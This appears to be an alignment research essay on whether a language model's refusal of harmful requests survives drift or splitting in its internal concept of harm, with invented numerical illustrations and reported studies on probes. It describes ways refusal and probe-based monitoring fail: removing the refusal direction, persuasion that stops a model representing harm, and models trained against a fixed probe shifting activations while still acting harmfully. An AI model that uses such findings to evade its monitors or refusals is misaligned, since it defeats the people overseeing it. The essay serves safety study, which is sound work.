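Here fᵢ is how active concept i is in the situation, and Vᵢ is how good or bad that concept is. For example, standing a few yards from a lion activates "tan", "lion" and "danger", and "danger" would make the total strongly negative.

Redefining a concept changes when fᵢ is active but leaves the weight Vᵢ alone, so the value applies to whatever the new definition covers. Merging concepts gives one weight to everything the merged concept covers. Abandoning a concept keeps fᵢ at zero, so the value has no effect. Splitting a concept also removes the old term, and the formula doesn't supply weights for the two new concepts. In a network, those weights would probably not start from zero, because the new concepts' directions would overlap with the old one and so inherit part of its effect.

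The formula for a free-standing switch has no term for harm, so the switch would keep firing at the word "poison" even if the concept of harm changed. A revision could affect the switch only by changing how the network represents the trigger.

A character-held value depends on the concept of the Assistant as well as the concept of harm. Revising the concept of harm affects a character-held value much as it affects a concept-read one, except that the Assistant's other traits may help settle cases the revision leaves open. Revising the concept of the Assistant can change the value even if the concept of harm stays the same.

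| Revision | Concept-read value | Free-standing switch | Character-held value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement of harm | Stays, and can use the finer distinctions | Stays the same | Stays, and can use the finer distinctions |
| Splitting of harm | Passes to both parts, one or neither | Stays the same | Passes to the parts that the Assistant would care about |
| Merging of harm with another concept | Spreads to everything in the merged concept | Stays the same | Spreads, unless the Assistant's other traits prevent it |
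| Redefinition of harm | Follows the new boundary | Keeps its old triggers | Follows the new boundary, unless this clashes with the Assistant's other traits |
| Abandonment of harm | Has no effect | Stays the same | Has no effect, unless another trait leads to the same behaviour |
| New representation of harm, same coverage | Stays only if the mechanism adjusts | Stays the same | Stays only if the link between the Assistant and harm adjusts |
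| Any revision of the Assistant | Stays the same | Stays the same | May change or disappear |

The table doesn't rank the arrangements, because it is only sometimes good for a value to stay the same when a concept changes. If a model learns that a common sweetener is toxic, an unchanged value will now be wrong. But if training slowly distorts the model's concept of honesty, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, an unchanged value offers some protection.

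### A numerical illustration

The following numbers are invented to show how a change of representation could break a refusal. Suppose a mechanism, called the *readout*, refuses a request whenever its reading along the harm direction exceeds 0.8. The harm direction is (1, 0), and a harmful request of strength 1.0 has the activation (1, 0). The readout's reading is 1.0, so the model refuses.

Further training then turns the harm direction by 40 degrees, to (cos 40°, sin 40°) = (0.77, 0.64). This is about as far as supervised fine-tuning turned Olmo 3's moral subspace. The model still represents the same request as just as harmful, but the request's activation is now (0.77, 0.64). If the readout stayed fixed along (1, 0), it gives 0.77 and the model answers, but if it turned with the concept, it gives 0.77² + 0.64² = 1.0 and the model refuses.

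A switch triggered by certain words would be unaffected by a change in concepts, as long as the representation of those words stayed the same. But it would miss an equally harmful request phrased in different words.

| Mechanism | Old request, before the turn | Old request, after the turn | Equally harmful request in new words, after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed readout | 1.0, refuses | 0.77, answers | 0.77, answers |
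| Readout that turns with the concept | 1.0, refuses | 1.0, refuses | 1.0, refuses |
| Switch tied to wording | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

After the turn, the fixed readout still catches requests with a strength above 0.8 / 0.77, or about 1.04. The model would stop refusing only requests with strengths between 0.8 and 1.04, so a test that used only extremely harmful requests would not reveal the problem. If the turn had been less than about 37 degrees, the original request would also have stayed above the threshold.

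Now suppose that harm splits into physical injury and financial loss, with perpendicular directions, and that the fixed readout still follows the old harm direction, which lies midway between them, 45 degrees from each. A request that would cause only one of these harms, at strength 1.0, has a reading of 0.71, and the model answers it. The model now refuses only requests that combine the two harms, such as one that would cause both at strength 1.0, which has a reading of 1.41.

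The result depends on how far apart the new directions are. If their cosine similarity is c, a readout midway between them gives √((1 + c) / 2) for a request of strength 1.0 along either one. This exceeds 0.8 when c is above 0.28. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. At that similarity, the midway readout would give 0.89 and the model would refuse both kinds of request. A readout aligned with only one of the new concepts would give 1.0 for that concept and 0.6 for the other, so the model would refuse only requests of the first kind.

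When a concept splits, turning can't solve the problem because there is no longer one direction to follow. Arbital suggests that, by default, everything the old concept turns out to consist of should inherit its value. A network could implement this with two readouts and refuse if either exceeded 0.8. But Arbital's default is a recommendation, and ordinary training won't necessarily produce such an arrangement.

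### What happens when real directions turn

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested something close to the fixed readout. He trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate unsafe from safe prompts in each of four base models. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat version and a reasoning version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, had turned by comparable amounts in the reasoning versions, so the direction for harm was not unusually unstable.

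The probes kept working in the successor models. Tsatsos measured the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. This was between 0.88 and 0.93 in the base models, and it changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 in the successors. If the turn alone had weakened the probe, as in the illustration, the probe would have kept a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups. In the reasoning models, that would have been 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

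The likely reason is that a readout needn't point along the concept's direction. Suppose the readout is (1, 0, 0) and the concept's direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), which gives a reading of 0.8. If the concept's direction moves to (0.8, 0, 0.6), it turns by 50 degrees, but the reading stays at 0.8 because the change is at right angles to the readout. In the illustration, the readout and the concept start out parallel, so any turn lowers the reading. When they start at an angle, a turn can lower the reading less, as here, or more if the concept turns further away from the readout.

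The probes' default threshold was less reliable than their ranking of requests. Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. A refusal mechanism also needs a threshold, so it could start making new mistakes even if it still ranked requests well.

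Other representations change more. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to models still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. An affine map (one that can turn, stretch and shift the activations) restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still there. Turning alone recovered only about half of what they had lost. Tsatsos started from finished base models, which may explain why his probes lasted.

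Such a map translates new activations into their old form, as de Blanc's map does for states. But researchers fitted it from outside the model, by comparing the activations of both versions on the same inputs. The same paper describes a separate failure in which newly trained probes also lost accuracy. The information was gone and no map could restore it, which is the closest equivalent of abandoning a concept.

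These studies tested probes that researchers had added, and Tsatsos didn't measure what the models did. A model's own readout can change during the same training as the concept. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifted in three models during further training on instructions, most in the early stages. The paper suggests, as a guess, that this drift may contribute to the loss of safety after such training.

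### New cases and inherited errors

The main argument for encoding values through concepts is that the values then extend to cases nobody trained for. A model that refuses because it recognises harm doesn't need training on every harmful request. Tsatsos's results support this only weakly. He compared his probes with a classifier that used only the characters in the prompt, which is effectively a switch tied to wording. He trained both on prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, then tested them on prompts from other sources.

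| Classifier | Prompts like those in training | Prompts from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Probe on activations, range over four models | 0.88–0.93 | 0.67–0.84 |

The figures again give the chance that an unsafe prompt scores higher than a safe one. The probes did better than the wording classifier on the new prompts, but the advantage was only 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, and every probe lost at least as much accuracy as the classifier. The probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm. A concept-read value that used the same information would make the same mistakes.

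It would also fail whenever persuasion stopped the model from representing a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that models accepted after various kinds of rewording. When the rewording consisted of a meaningless string of characters, the harm score still classified at least 91% of the accepted requests as harmful in all three models, so the models had apparently represented the harm but failed to refuse. When the rewording was persuasive, the score classified 42% as harmful in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen2. In many of the remaining cases, the persuasion had probably changed how the model represented the request, so even a perfect link between the representation of harm and refusal wouldn't have helped.

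A switch doesn't have this weakness, because an argument about whether poison is harmful still contains the word "poison", which triggers the switch. But a switch's triggers go out of date. Training on last year's fraud requests might produce a switch that responds only to last year's phrases, and the model would need new training to handle a new kind of fraud.

Another common objection to switches is that they are easy to remove. In one test on Olmo 3, whose refusal seems to depend on little besides harm, removing the refusal direction lowered refusals from 25% to zero and hardly affected moral judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* attributes this to refusal occupying a narrow channel with few links to the rest of the model's moral knowledge.

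However, a value that depends on the model's concepts also needs a final step that turns those concepts into behaviour, and that step can be just as easy to remove. Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on much broader moral content, yet removing a single direction still disrupts it. Here, though, the removal also damages the model's moral judgement. Depending on more of the model's knowledge may therefore make a value only slightly harder to remove, but harder to remove without damaging other abilities.

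A value held through the Assistant's character helps most when a concept splits. Suppose a model learns in training that the Assistant asks for consent before acting for a user, and the concept of consent later divides into explicit approval and free choice. A value read from the old concept doesn't determine which of the two to respect. A model that represents the Assistant as considerate can work out that a considerate person would object to getting approval through manipulation, because its training text describes many such people.

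But the training examples may not establish that the Assistant is considerate. If approval and free choice always went together in training, a considerate assistant and one that follows a rule about approval would have given the same replies, so the examples aren't evidence for one over the other. If the considerate one was three times as probable before training, it is still three times as probable afterwards, however many examples there were. The model would then protect free choice about 75% of the time. If it were later trained on a lot of text describing AI assistants as rule-followers, the two characters might become equally probable and the figure would fall to 50%, even though its concept of consent hadn't changed.

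### Redundant copies of a value

A network may store several copies of a value, so that the failure of one wouldn't matter, but this redundancy helps much less if every copy depends on the same concept. If five copies each failed 20% of the time and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If all five depended on the same concept of harm, an error in that concept would affect them all, and the joint failure rate would stay near 20%.

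Refusal seems to have several directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens refusal, builds on this finding but repeats the warning from Wollschläger and colleagues that perpendicular directions needn't be independent. Counting directions therefore overstates how much protection they provide.

Copies help most if they differ. In the numerical illustration, suppose the model has two readouts, one 20 degrees to each side of the original harm direction, and refuses if either exceeds 0.8. Both initially give 0.94 for the request of strength 1.0. After the concept turns by 40 degrees, one readout is 20 degrees away from it and still gives 0.94, so the model refuses even though the other is 60 degrees away and gives 0.5.

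The two new readouts also cause more mistaken refusals. Suppose a harmless request has a reading of 0.6 along the original direction and 0.8 at right angles to it. It would have passed the single readout, but one of the new readouts gives 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.84, so the model now refuses.

Two copies of a value would be most useful if one were stored separately and the other were read through concepts. A separately stored switch for refusal could keep working if the model's concept of harm became distorted, while the copy that relies on the concept could catch harmful requests phrased in new words. But the two would disagree after a legitimate revision. If the model learned that a substance was safe after all, the switch would still trigger refusals, and the model would need some way to decide which copy to follow.

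### Retraining the concept and the readout together

Another reply is that concepts and readouts change together. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so if a change in the concept of harm caused wrong refusals, training would correct the readout. This correction happens only if the training includes cases in which the mistake matters. Long training on programming problems could change the concept of harm without including any such cases.

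In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to avoid activations that a probe classified as harmful or dishonest. When they kept the probe fixed, the activations soon moved to the side it classified as harmless, but the models still behaved harmfully. Harmful behaviour fell substantially when they kept updating the probe to fit the changing activations. This training optimised directly against the probe, which ordinary training wouldn't do, so a fixed readout would probably fail more slowly in practice.

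Even with the updated probe, the models didn't learn to refuse harmful requests, and often treated them as harmless instead. In one example, a model asked about making a bomb said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A newly trained probe could still separate harmful text from harmless text, so the concept of harm had survived. The behaviour was safer because the model interpreted the request differently. Keeping a concept and a readout aligned doesn't determine which of them training will change.

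Retraining on correct examples can also teach a readout the wrong direction. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the training data improved the answers for newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but reversed them for chat messages, so that the models tended to mistake human messages for AI ones and vice versa. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news texts showed the same reversal. The models seem to have learned to read a direction that separates human from AI news but orders chat messages the opposite way.

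Laubrock found a better outcome for negated statements. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training largely fixed the answers. Together, these results show that training can greatly improve or worsen a readout while the information it could use stays available.

Developers could also keep the representations stable. *RefusalGuard* stabilises the components that control refusal while the model learns a new task, and reports substantially better safety afterwards in several model families. This protects a value against accidental drift, but it would also preserve any mistakes in those components.

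Neither method determines what should happen when a concept splits. The researchers who updated their probes kept the same labelled examples, which is reasonable if a concept has only moved. But if "consent" has split in two, the old labels don't show which part matters, because they predate the distinction.

### Repair by explicit reasoning

The last reply is that a model could notice the problem and reason its way to the right behaviour. An Arbital article recommends something similar for people. In its example, a species values warmth but feels no warmth when it thinks of vibrating particles. The article suggests a rule of imagining warmth whenever one imagines such particles, so that the old feelings attach to the new description.

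Written reasoning could do the same for a model. In the numerical illustration, the fixed readout gave 0.77 after the concept had turned. If the model then wrote that the request would injure someone, and that sentence raised the reading by 0.1, the model would refuse again. In the small test on GPT-OSS-20B, supplied arguments reversed refusals in both directions, which suggests that reasoning can have this effect.

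To make the repair without outside help, the model would first have to notice that something was wrong. A reading of 0.77 could mean either that the request is mildly harmful or that the concept's direction has rotated. The model's reasoning would also have to affect whether it refuses. Llama 3.1 8B normally decides this before it writes anything, so it would need to reason before replying.

Reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct refusal. Reblitz-Richardson points out that if arguments can change a refusal, an adversary can supply them. A model that had redefined harm might construct a bad argument on its own, because it would reason with the revised concept.

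Arbital suggests testing a proposed repair by imagining what one would have grown up to value if one had always known the new facts. Developers could run a rough version of this test by training a new model on text that already contains the revised concept, giving it the original examples of good behaviour, and comparing its choices with those of the repaired model. The comparison would be informative if the concept had moved or become more precise. If it had split, the original examples might fit either part, and the new model's choice would depend on what else it had learned to value.
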